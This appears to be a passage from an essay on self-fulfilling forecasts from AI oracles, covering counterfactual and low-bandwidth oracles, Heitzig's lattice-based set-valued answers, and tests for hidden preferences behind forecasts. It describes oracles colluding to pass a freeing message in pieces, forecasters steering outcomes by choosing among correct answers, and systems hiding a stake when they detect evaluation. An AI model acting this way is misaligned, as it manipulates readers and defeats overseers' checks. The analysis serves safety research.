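Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that such an answer describes the wrong world. The answer assumes that nobody reads it, and anyone who has read it knows this is false. This matters most for events that happen only because of a warning. Suppose a mayor wants to know whether an evacuation will finish before a flood arrives, and will order one only if the oracle predicts the flood. In the world without readers nobody evacuates, so the oracle can't report how the evacuation would go. She could ask for a forecast conditional on ordering the evacuation, but that doesn't help when the forecast affects events through people's confidence rather than through an order.

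### A short list of permitted answers

People read every answer from Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the "low-bandwidth oracle", and its reward depends on what happens afterwards. As a safeguard, it can give only answers from a permitted list, which might contain just "yes" and "no", or every message too short to manipulate anyone. If the question is which of several shares will do best next week, the reward could fall in equal steps from 1 for naming the best to 0 for naming the worst.

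The oracle must care only about its next reward. Otherwise, it could spread a dangerous message over several answers that are harmless individually. Two oracles could also do this together. Suppose the operators trust messages of up to five bits, which allow 32 possibilities, but have a question with 1,024 possible answers, which requires ten bits. They might ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second. Unless they can check and reward the first half before asking for the second, both oracles could gain by each supplying half of a message that frees them.

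Limiting an oracle to a short list of answers makes it less able to persuade, but it can still influence the outcome. Suppose an oracle may answer only "the bank will fail" or "the bank will survive", and earns a point for being right. With the depositors described earlier, a prediction of failure is slightly more likely to come true than a prediction of survival. The oracle therefore predicts failure, and that one bit is enough to start the run. For this reason, Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend questions that are "top answer preserving", meaning that the best answer is the same as if the oracle had stayed silent. They think the worst questions are those where the oracle can make an unlikely outcome likely just by naming it.

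### Spreading the influence over many traders

A market can reduce each forecaster's influence without hiding anything from readers. Oesterheld and colleagues model a market in which each trader has a weight, roughly her share of the money in the market, and the weights add up to 1. All traders report at the same time. The published forecast, p̂, is the weighted average of their reports, and each trader is scored on her own report with a strictly proper scoring rule.

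If a trader with weight w raises her report by one percentage point, the published forecast rises by only w points. Her influence term shrinks by the same factor, while her accuracy term stays the same size. With two outcomes, a report p strictly between 0 and 1 that maximises her score satisfies

p − f(p̂) = w × f′(p̂) × g(p)/g′(p),

which is the lone forecaster's error formula multiplied by her weight. For the petrol forecast, with equally weighted traders and the quadratic score, this gives:

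| Traders | Published forecast | True probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.675 | 0.6225 |
| 2 | 0.627 | 0.608 |
| 10 | 0.6045 | 0.6013 |
| 100 | 0.6004 | 0.6001 |

With a hundred traders, the forecast is almost exactly the fixed point of 0.6. Oesterheld and colleagues prove more generally that the reports, the published forecast and the true probability all lie within any chosen distance of one another if every trader is small enough.

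The result assumes that every trader knows the reaction function, that this function is continuous, and that each trader reports once. It also assumes that the reports form an equilibrium, in which no trader could do better by changing only her own report, but the proof doesn't show that such an equilibrium exists. The model leaves out private information, which is the usual reason for running a market.

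Above all, every trader must be small. Suppose one petrol trader has half the total weight, and thousands of tiny traders share the rest. The small traders report the true probability, 0.604, but the large trader reports 0.622, so the published forecast is 0.613. A reader would get a more accurate forecast by copying a small trader, but if everyone did that, the small traders' reports would affect the outcome and the model would no longer apply. In the sequential market described earlier, where each trader replaces the current forecast with her own, the last trader alone sets the final forecast, however little money she has.

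A small weight also reduces the effect of a stake in the outcome, but a large enough stake can offset this. A petrol trader with 1% of the weight exaggerates the probability of a shortage by about 0.1 percentage points if a shortage is worth 1 point to her, and by about 7.5 percentage points if it is worth 100.

Dilution doesn't determine which fixed point the market reaches. If a thousand small traders in the bank-run example each expect the others to report 0.9, each does best to report very nearly 0.9, and the bank will probably fail. The same traders could equally have settled near 0.1. The design does nothing to prevent the bank's failure, even though no trader chose it.

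### Reporting a set of probabilities

Heitzig tries to remove this remaining selection. He accepts that forecasts influence events, since people consult an oracle to act on its answer. He worries that, because several answers are usually correct, "choosing among them is an act" that a capable machine could learn to use for its own ends.

In his main example, a founder asks an oracle how likely her startup is to succeed. Her investors will read the answer too, and a high one will bring in more money and effort. Answers of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 would each be correct once announced, and the chance of success is 0.4 if the oracle gives no answer. An oracle that picked the correct answer with the highest expected quadratic score would reject 0.8 and, like the bank forecaster, be indifferent between 0.1 and 0.9. The founder's prospects would then depend on how the oracle breaks the tie. Oesterheld and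 colleagues prove that under any strictly proper rule, a correct answer that lies between two others never scores best.

Heitzig has the oracle report a set of probabilities instead. Requiring only that the resulting probability fall in the set is too weak. The single-member sets {0.1} and {0.9} both pass, so the oracle would still have to choose, and the whole range from 0 to 1 always passes. A reader may also narrow the set, for example by acting on 40% after hearing "10% to 40%", and the report should still hold if they do.

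Let f(C) be the probability of success when people act on the set C, and let f(∅) be the probability when the oracle gives no answer. Heitzig calls a set strongly self-consistent if

C = {f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C}.

In words, the set contains exactly the probabilities that can result when people act on some part of it, including no part at all.

Call the right-hand side F(C). A larger set has all the parts of a smaller one and some new ones, so enlarging C never removes anything from F(C). An operator with this property is monotone, and a theorem by Bronisław Knaster and Alfred Tarski guarantees that it has a smallest fixed point. The proof is short:

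- Take every set C for which F(C) lies inside C, and let M be what all these sets have in common.
- M lies inside each such C, so F(M) lies inside F(C), and therefore inside C. Since this is true of every such C, F(M) lies inside M.
- Applying F again, F(F(M)) lies inside F(M). So F(M) is one of the sets we started with, and M lies inside it.
- M and F(M) are therefore equal. Every other fixed point was also among the original sets, so M is the smallest.

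Heitzig's rule is to report M. Unlike Simon's proof, Heitzig's doesn't require the reaction to the forecast to be free of jumps, so an answer exists even in the COVID-19 example. In that example, M is the set containing just 0 and 1, which is correct but gives the government no information. If the forecast has no influence, M is a single number, the ordinary probability.

### From the baseline to an equilibrium

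The answer is easy to calculate if the oracle may report only intervals and the reaction meets two conditions. First, the reaction to a single number must have no jumps and never fall as the number rises. Second, the reaction to an interval must lie among the reactions to the individual numbers in it. Heitzig proves that the smallest self-consistent interval then runs from f(∅), the no-information baseline, to the fixed point reached by starting at f(∅) and repeatedly announcing the latest result.

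Suppose the founder and her investors treat any range as its midpoint. Given the reaction to single numbers that Heitzig specifies, the sequence starts at the baseline of 40% and continues with 31%, 23%, 17% and 14%, approaching 10%. The oracle therefore reports a range of 10% to 40%. Everyone acts on the midpoint, 25%, and the chance of success becomes about 18%, which is inside the range. If they acted on 40%, the chance would be 31%, which is also inside.

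For the petrol forecast, the same rule gives a range of 50% to 60%. The counterfactual oracle would report 50%, and a market of small traders would publish roughly 60%.

The interval doesn't always end at the nearest equilibrium. With a baseline of 60%, the founder's chances are closer to 90% than to 10%, but a report of 60% to 90% could be false, because someone who acted on the 60% would bring the chance of success down to 54%.

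Heitzig's version of the story breaks the second condition, because ambiguity unsettles the founder and pulls her chances back towards 0.4. If the set doesn't have to be an interval, the smallest one then contains everything from 10% to about 26%, plus scattered points between there and 40%.

### The author of the rule

The smallest set leaves out 0.8 and 0.9, although either would be a correct answer. Heitzig therefore offers an "even-handed" alternative, the smallest self-consistent set that contains the baseline and every correct single answer. For the startup, this set runs from 0.1 to 0.9. He doesn't decide which rule is better, but notes that under either the oracle has nothing to select.

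The founder has reason to care which rule is used. If people act on the midpoint, a report of 10% to 40% gives her an 18% chance of success, and a report of 10% to 90% gives her about 42%. Both reports are self-consistent, so whoever picks the rule chooses between them. A person now makes this choice instead of a machine, and makes it in advance and in public. That is safer, but the choice still affects her chance of success.

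A rule that favours no outcome isn't necessarily the best rule. Suppose the bank has a 65% chance of failing if nobody publishes a forecast. Heitzig's interval is 65% to 90%, and if depositors act on the midpoint, the bank fails with a probability of about 80%. A published forecast of 10% would have been equally correct. The code that Bengio and colleagues put around their predictor could select that forecast as the least harmful. Heitzig presents his rule, which has no preference between outcomes, as a candidate for the same step, but a preference for the bank's survival seems worth having for the depositors' sake.

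### Getting an honest set

Sets of probabilities are also hard to reward. Suppose a forecaster believes only that the chance of rain is between 60% and 80%. One report may have a higher expected score than another if the chance is 60%, and a lower one if it is 80%, so she can't tell which is better. *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (Singh, Chau and Muandet, 2025) traces earlier impossibility results for strictly proper scoring of sets to this indecision.

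Singh and colleagues have the person who will use the forecast announce how he will turn a range of probabilities into a decision. If he announces that he will average the two ends, a forecaster whose range is centred on 70% can report any other range with the same centre and do equally well. They therefore have him announce only the chance that he will use each method. If he might use either the low end or the high end, she has to get both right. They prove that a randomised score of this kind can be strictly proper.

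Heitzig avoids the problem by having a network predict a single probability of success for each report that the oracle might make, rather than a set. Developers train the network with an ordinary proper score, and a separate program uses its predictions to find the smallest self-consistent set. Training gives the network no incentive to favour any fixed point as long as its reward never depends on which one the program finds. This condition is similar to consequence-invariance.

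However, only the oracle's published report is ever tested against an outcome, and Heitzig lists estimating f for all the other reports as an open problem. The baseline is a particularly weak point. Suppose the network wrongly estimates the founder's chance of success without an answer at 81% instead of 40%. That is just above the unstable fixed point at 80%, so the program reports 81% to 90%. Everyone acts on the midpoint, and her chance of success becomes about 86%. The published range and the network's prediction for that report are both correct, so the mistake that decided the outcome never lowers the network's score. The operators could discover the mistake only by sometimes withholding the answer at random and seeing what happened, as they do with the counterfactual oracle.

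## How could an observer tell whether preferences lie behind a forecast?

An observer can also learn about a forecaster when some of her answers are withheld at random. A forecaster who can't affect the weather makes the same honest report whether or not she wants rain, but if her report can change the event, her wishes may show in what she publishes.

The observer has to look at how the reports change, because the outcomes alone prove little. In *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026), people did the same choice task five times while an AI system predicted their choices. Prediction accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2%, although the system followed a fixed policy and did not learn. Accuracy rose because the people changed, and the system had no preference that could explain the rise.

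### Three forecasters and one reaction

The following test is the author's own calculation, not a published experiment. A newspaper pays three forecasters by the quadratic score for the probability of a petrol shortage. They all know that publishing a forecast of p makes the true probability

f(p) = 0.6 + α(p − 0.6),

where α is the slope of the reaction, which was 0.3 in the original petrol example. The first forecaster always reports the fixed point, 0.6. The second maximizes her expected score. The third maximizes her expected score plus a private 0.2 points if there is a shortage, perhaps because she owns oil shares.

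Let v be the private value of a shortage, which is 0 for the second forecaster and 0.2 for the third. Each of them raises her report until a further small increase would gain her nothing:

4(f(p) − p) + α(4p − 2 + v) = 0.

These are the accuracy and influence terms from before, with v added to what a shortage is worth to her. Since f(p) − p equals (1 − α)(0.6 − p), the solution is

p = 0.6 + α(0.4 + v) / (4(1 − 2α)).

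| Slope, α | Reports the fixed point | Maximizes her score | Maximizes her score plus 0.2 for a shortage |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 0.6 | 0.581 | 0.572 |
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.6125 | 0.619 |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.675 | 0.7125 |

With no influence, the three reports are identical. With a slope of 0.3 they all differ, and an observer who knows f and knows that the third forecaster is maximizing something of this form can work backwards:

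v = 4(1 − 2α)(p − 0.6)/α − 0.4.

If the forecaster reports 0.7125, her hidden stake is 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20, which means a shortage is worth 0.20 points of score to her. If she cared only about causing a shortage and not about her score, she would report 1.

The formula works only when the slope is below 0.5. Above that, the best report is always 0 or 1, so an observer can infer much less from it. At a slope of 0.6, for example, the second and third forecasters both report 1, as would anyone whose private value of a shortage was above about −0.27.

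### Moving the fixed point

If the observer applied the formula to the first forecaster, he would get v = −0.4 and conclude that she dislikes shortages. Someone who really did lose 0.4 points from a shortage would also report 0.6, at every slope below 0.5, so varying the slope can't tell the two apart. (The newspaper's hypothetical fine of 0.40 points made a score-maximizer honest in the same way.)

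Varying the fixed point can. If it is c instead of 0.6, the best report is c + α(4c − 2 + v)/(4(1 − 2α)). At a slope of 0.3, this gives:

| Forecaster | Fixed point 0.4 | Fixed point 0.5 | Fixed point 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports the fixed point | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Maximizes her score | 0.325 | 0.5 | 0.675 |
| Score plus 0.2 for a shortage | 0.3625 | 0.5375 | 0.7125 |
| Score minus 0.4 for a shortage | 0.25 | 0.425 | 0.6 |

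The middle column isolates the stake. When the fixed point is 0.5, the score gives her no reason to depart from it, so any departure must come from something else. The outer columns provide a check. The plain score-maximizer exaggerates by 0.075 in opposite directions, which averages to zero, while the third forecaster's departures average +0.0375, again implying a stake of 0.2.

A forecaster who reports only fixed points can still prefer one outcome and act on that preference if there are several fixed points to choose from. Heitzig worries that an oracle could learn to exploit this choice. Suppose that 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 would each be a correct probability of a bank's failure if announced. The expected quadratic score is the same for 0.1 and 0.9, so it can't explain why a forecaster regularly picks one over the other. The observer could ask for the probability of failure in some trials and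 of survival in others. A forecaster who answers 0.9 for failure and 0.1 for survival favours failure. One who answers 0.9 to both questions may just favour large numbers.

### Adapting to a change in influence

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) counts something as an agent if it would change its behaviour were its actions to have different effects. A firm that sets a price to maximize profit would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe would not change if the pipe were wider, so it isn't an agent.

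Their definition also separates what an agent values for its own sake from what it uses to get something else. To test a variable, the experimenter cuts it off from everything it affects, then changes how it behaves. If the agent still adapts, it may value the variable for its own sake. The experimenter then cuts off the effects of the agent's own decision. If the adaptation stops, the agent had been adapting for the sake of those effects.

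Both checks can be applied to the petrol forecasters. Suppose the newspaper switches to a flat fee, so that a shortage no longer affects anyone's score. The second forecaster stops caring how drivers react. The third still cares, and publishes 1 if a high forecast causes shortages and 0 if it prevents them, so she values a shortage for itself, while the second valued it only for the points. The first forecaster keeps reporting the fixed point and changes her report if the fixed point moves. But she would also follow a change in the probability if nobody read or scored her forecast, so she isn't adapting it for the sake of its effects.

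The answer depends on which variables the observer includes. The third forecaster seems to want shortages for their own sake if he leaves out her oil shares, but as a way to make money if he includes them.

### Would a thermostat pass?

The newspaper could instead use a simple controller that raises the forecast when shortages happen in fewer than 63.375% of weeks and lowers it when they happen in more. At a slope of 0.3 it settles at 0.7125, the third forecaster's report, but it fails the test when the slope changes. If people stop reading the forecast, shortages happen in 60% of weeks whatever the forecast is, so the controller keeps raising its number until it reaches 1, while the third forecaster goes back to 0.6. At a slope of −0.3 the controller also climbs to 1, which cuts the probability of a shortage to 48%, while the third forecaster would report 0.572.

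A program with a cruder rule could do better at first. If it stores 0.6 for unread forecasts and 0.7125 for published ones, it matches the third forecaster in both situations. It fails only when the observer tries a reaction it has no entry for.

Kenton and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about real thermostats. If the heater began to cool the room, the thermostat would still switch it on in the cold. But its designers would have built it differently had they known, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does count as an agent. They say the same about most policies trained by reinforcement learning, which stop adapting when training ends. An observer who wants to know where a machine's exaggeration comes from should therefore test the finished version and also retrain it with a different reaction.

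A short program that solved the equation above for every reaction would pass all these versions of the test. The test shows that reports depend on the value of an outcome as they would if the forecaster had a preference, but it doesn't show that anything feels a desire.

### Reading incentives from a diagram

An observer can sometimes identify a motive to influence events before seeing any reports. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) draw a decision problem as a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. They prove that an agent can have an "instrumental control incentive" on a variable only if a path of arrows leads from the decision through that variable to the agent's utility. For the petrol forecasters, the path runs from the report to the shortage to the score. If nobody reads the forecast, there is no arrow from the report to the shortage, so the forecasters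 have no such incentive to influence the shortage.

From this, the newspaper can learn which arrangements to worry about, but not which forecaster it has hired. The first and second forecasters work under the same arrangement, but the first ignores the incentive. The diagram doesn't measure the strength of an incentive, so it is the same for slopes of 0.01 and 0.3. It shows the third forecaster's private 0.2 only if someone already knows to include it.

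A causal diagram can also mislead by leaving out a path. Everitt and colleagues consider a recommender system that earns points for clicks, which gives it an incentive to make users' opinions more predictable. To remove that incentive, they suggest rewarding it for the clicks predicted by a separate model of the original user. Kenton and colleagues reply that whether this works depends on how developers build the model. If they fit it to records of users whom earlier recommendations had already influenced, a change in how people respond to influence will change the model's predictions and therefore the recommender's policy. This restores the path through users' opinions, which the original diagram doesn't show.

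### Measures of goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, treat this as a matter of degree. They measure how much better an observer can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a given goal, with some level of competence, than by assuming that it chooses at random. In their example, a mouse moves towards cheese 80% of the time. The best goal-based prediction has an average log score of −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a 50–50 prediction, so the mouse's goal-directedness is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always moved towards the cheese would get the maximum, 0.69.

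The same calculation applies to a forecaster who can publish only a high or a low number. Suppose the high number makes shortages more likely in half of all cities and less likely in the other half, by the same amount. If 80% of the time she picks whichever number makes a shortage more likely, her goal-directedness towards shortages is also 0.19. Her goal-directedness is zero where her forecast has no influence, as MacDermott and colleagues prove for any outcome that a system can't affect. The measure doesn't distinguish between causing and preventing an outcome, so a forecaster who prevented shortages equally reliably would also get 0.19.

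The answer depends on which variable the observer measures. Any deterministic forecaster counts as perfectly directed towards publishing the number it publishes. MacDermott and colleagues warn that, for the same reason, we would learn little from measuring a language model against its own text. They also note that a low result may only mean that the observer has picked the wrong variable.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that any such measure is objective. A mouse's behaviour may fit the goal of getting this piece of cheese, getting any cheese, or ending its hunger. They conclude that these measures show only how well a formal model fits a system. That is a fair objection to treating the third forecaster's 0.2 as a quantity inside her head, and the test can't show whether she wants a shortage, higher petrol prices or a better story for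 the newspaper. But the observer can still use the 0.2 to make a testable prediction of what she will report under a reaction he hasn't tried.

Rajcic and Søgaard also describe a method from 2025 that first measures what an agent can do, then compares its behaviour with the best it could have done with those abilities. For forecasts, the observer would ask the forecaster what would happen after each possible report. If she answers correctly and still publishes the fixed point, she isn't using influence she knows she has. If she answers wrongly, a report that looks honest may just be the result of a miscalculation.

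### What defeats the test

Outside a laboratory, the observer rarely knows f. In Wisconsin's schools, the estimate was consistent with a slope anywhere from about −0.9 to +0.15, so an observer couldn't tell even which way a hidden stake would push a forecast. The observer could learn the slope by publishing randomly altered forecasts and recording the outcomes, but few newspapers would agree to publish them.

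An observer could also mistake a forecaster's false belief about f for a preference. If the second forecaster wrongly believes that the slope is 0.346, she reports 0.7125 even with no stake. Tests around both 0.4 and 0.6 would expose this particular mistake, because it exaggerates her reports equally in opposite directions. In principle, an observer can also infer beliefs from behaviour. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) simulates a doctor whose treatments change as the experimenter changes the causes of a disease, and reconstructs those causes quite accurately from the treatments, even when the doctor makes mistakes. But the method requires the observer to know the doctor's utility function, whereas here the observer is trying to discover the forecaster's preferences. It also assumes that the treatment doesn't alter the variables the observer is trying to learn about.

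A forecaster who doesn't know that anyone reads her work has no reason to exaggerate, whatever she wants. This is why Kenton and colleagues require the agent to be aware of each change, either because someone tells it or because it can learn from repeated trials.

Preferences are harder to detect in a forecaster who knows she is being tested. The third forecaster could hide her stake by reporting 0.675, which would lose her about 0.001 points. Posing as the first forecaster would lose her about 0.010. Either loss is minor if she expects more influence later. Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that AI systems can already detect when someone is evaluating them and change their behaviour. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) addresses this problem by combining behavioural tests with probes of a model's internal representations.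 A probe might reveal that a network was calculating how drivers would react, but that wouldn't by itself show a preference, because an honest forecaster has to make the same calculation.

Training can also leave a model with a habit that resembles a preference. The outer loops described earlier are one possible cause, and *Joint Scoring Rules* mentions another, economic competition, since customers may keep buying whichever forecasting model has the best record. A fixed habit should fail when the observer reverses the reaction, but this test could not distinguish a preference from a habit general enough to adjust correctly every time.

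The stake may not be a single number either. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) finds that a mixture of several preference rankings often predicts a language model's choices better than one ranking. Suppose a model values a shortage at +0.4 in half of its answers and −0.4 in the other half. With a slope of 0.3 and a fixed point of 0.6, it will report 0.75 and 0.6, which average 0.675. An observer who saw only the average would mistake the model for a score-maximizer with no stake.

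Producing a good outcome does not show a preference for it either. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) studied models playing games with environmental consequences and found that the environment could benefit because a model was pursuing its own payoff. The second petrol forecaster likewise makes a shortage more likely without caring whether one happens.

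### An experiment that seems to be missing

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared a language model's forecasts with and without influence over the outcome. The closest is *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026), in which models forecast the results of research ideas that they or other models had written. On average, models were only 0.01 standard deviations more optimistic about their own ideas than other models were about the same ideas (95% interval −0.06 to 0.08). This is good evidence against a bias towards their own ideas. But the forecasts couldn't affect the results, so even a model that strongly preferred its idea to succeed couldn't have helped it by changing its forecast.

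The missing experiment could use computer-generated events, so that researchers control how the forecast affects the outcome. They would tell a model what f is, ask for a probability p, and have the computer draw the outcome with probability f(p). To give the outcome real consequences, they could let it decide whether a charity receives £10. In matching control prompts, it would decide only the colour of a light.

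Each prompt would need versions with slopes of −0.3, 0 and 0.3 and fixed points of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. In half of them the charity would be paid if the event happened, and in the other half if it didn't. The rest of the wording would have to stay the same, because a single sentence can change a model's answer. In *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026), three commercial models analysed identical data on whether investors can time a market. Anthropic's Opus reached a positive conclusion 32% of the time when the instructions added that timing was very unlikely to work, 46% with no added sentence, and 61% when the added sentence said that earlier research had found a real signal.

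If the researchers told the model to maximize its score and it reported 0.675, it would only have followed instructions. They should therefore also ask for the probability that will be correct once the model has answered, which is always the fixed point. They could separately ask what would happen after other reports, to check that the model understood how its report affects the outcome.

A small sample is enough if the forecast strongly influences the outcome. Suppose a score-maximizing model's reports scatter around its best report with a standard deviation of five percentage points. At a slope of 0.3, about 30 independent reports would be enough to estimate v with a standard error of 0.05, which is precise enough to detect a stake of 0.2. The same precision would take about 1,000 reports at a slope of 0.1 and more than 150,000 at 0.01, so a stake is much easier to detect in a laboratory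 than in newspaper forecasts. A model with a stake in the donation should raise its forecast when that makes the payment more likely and lower it when the reaction is reversed, but show no such pattern when the outcome only changes the colour of a light.
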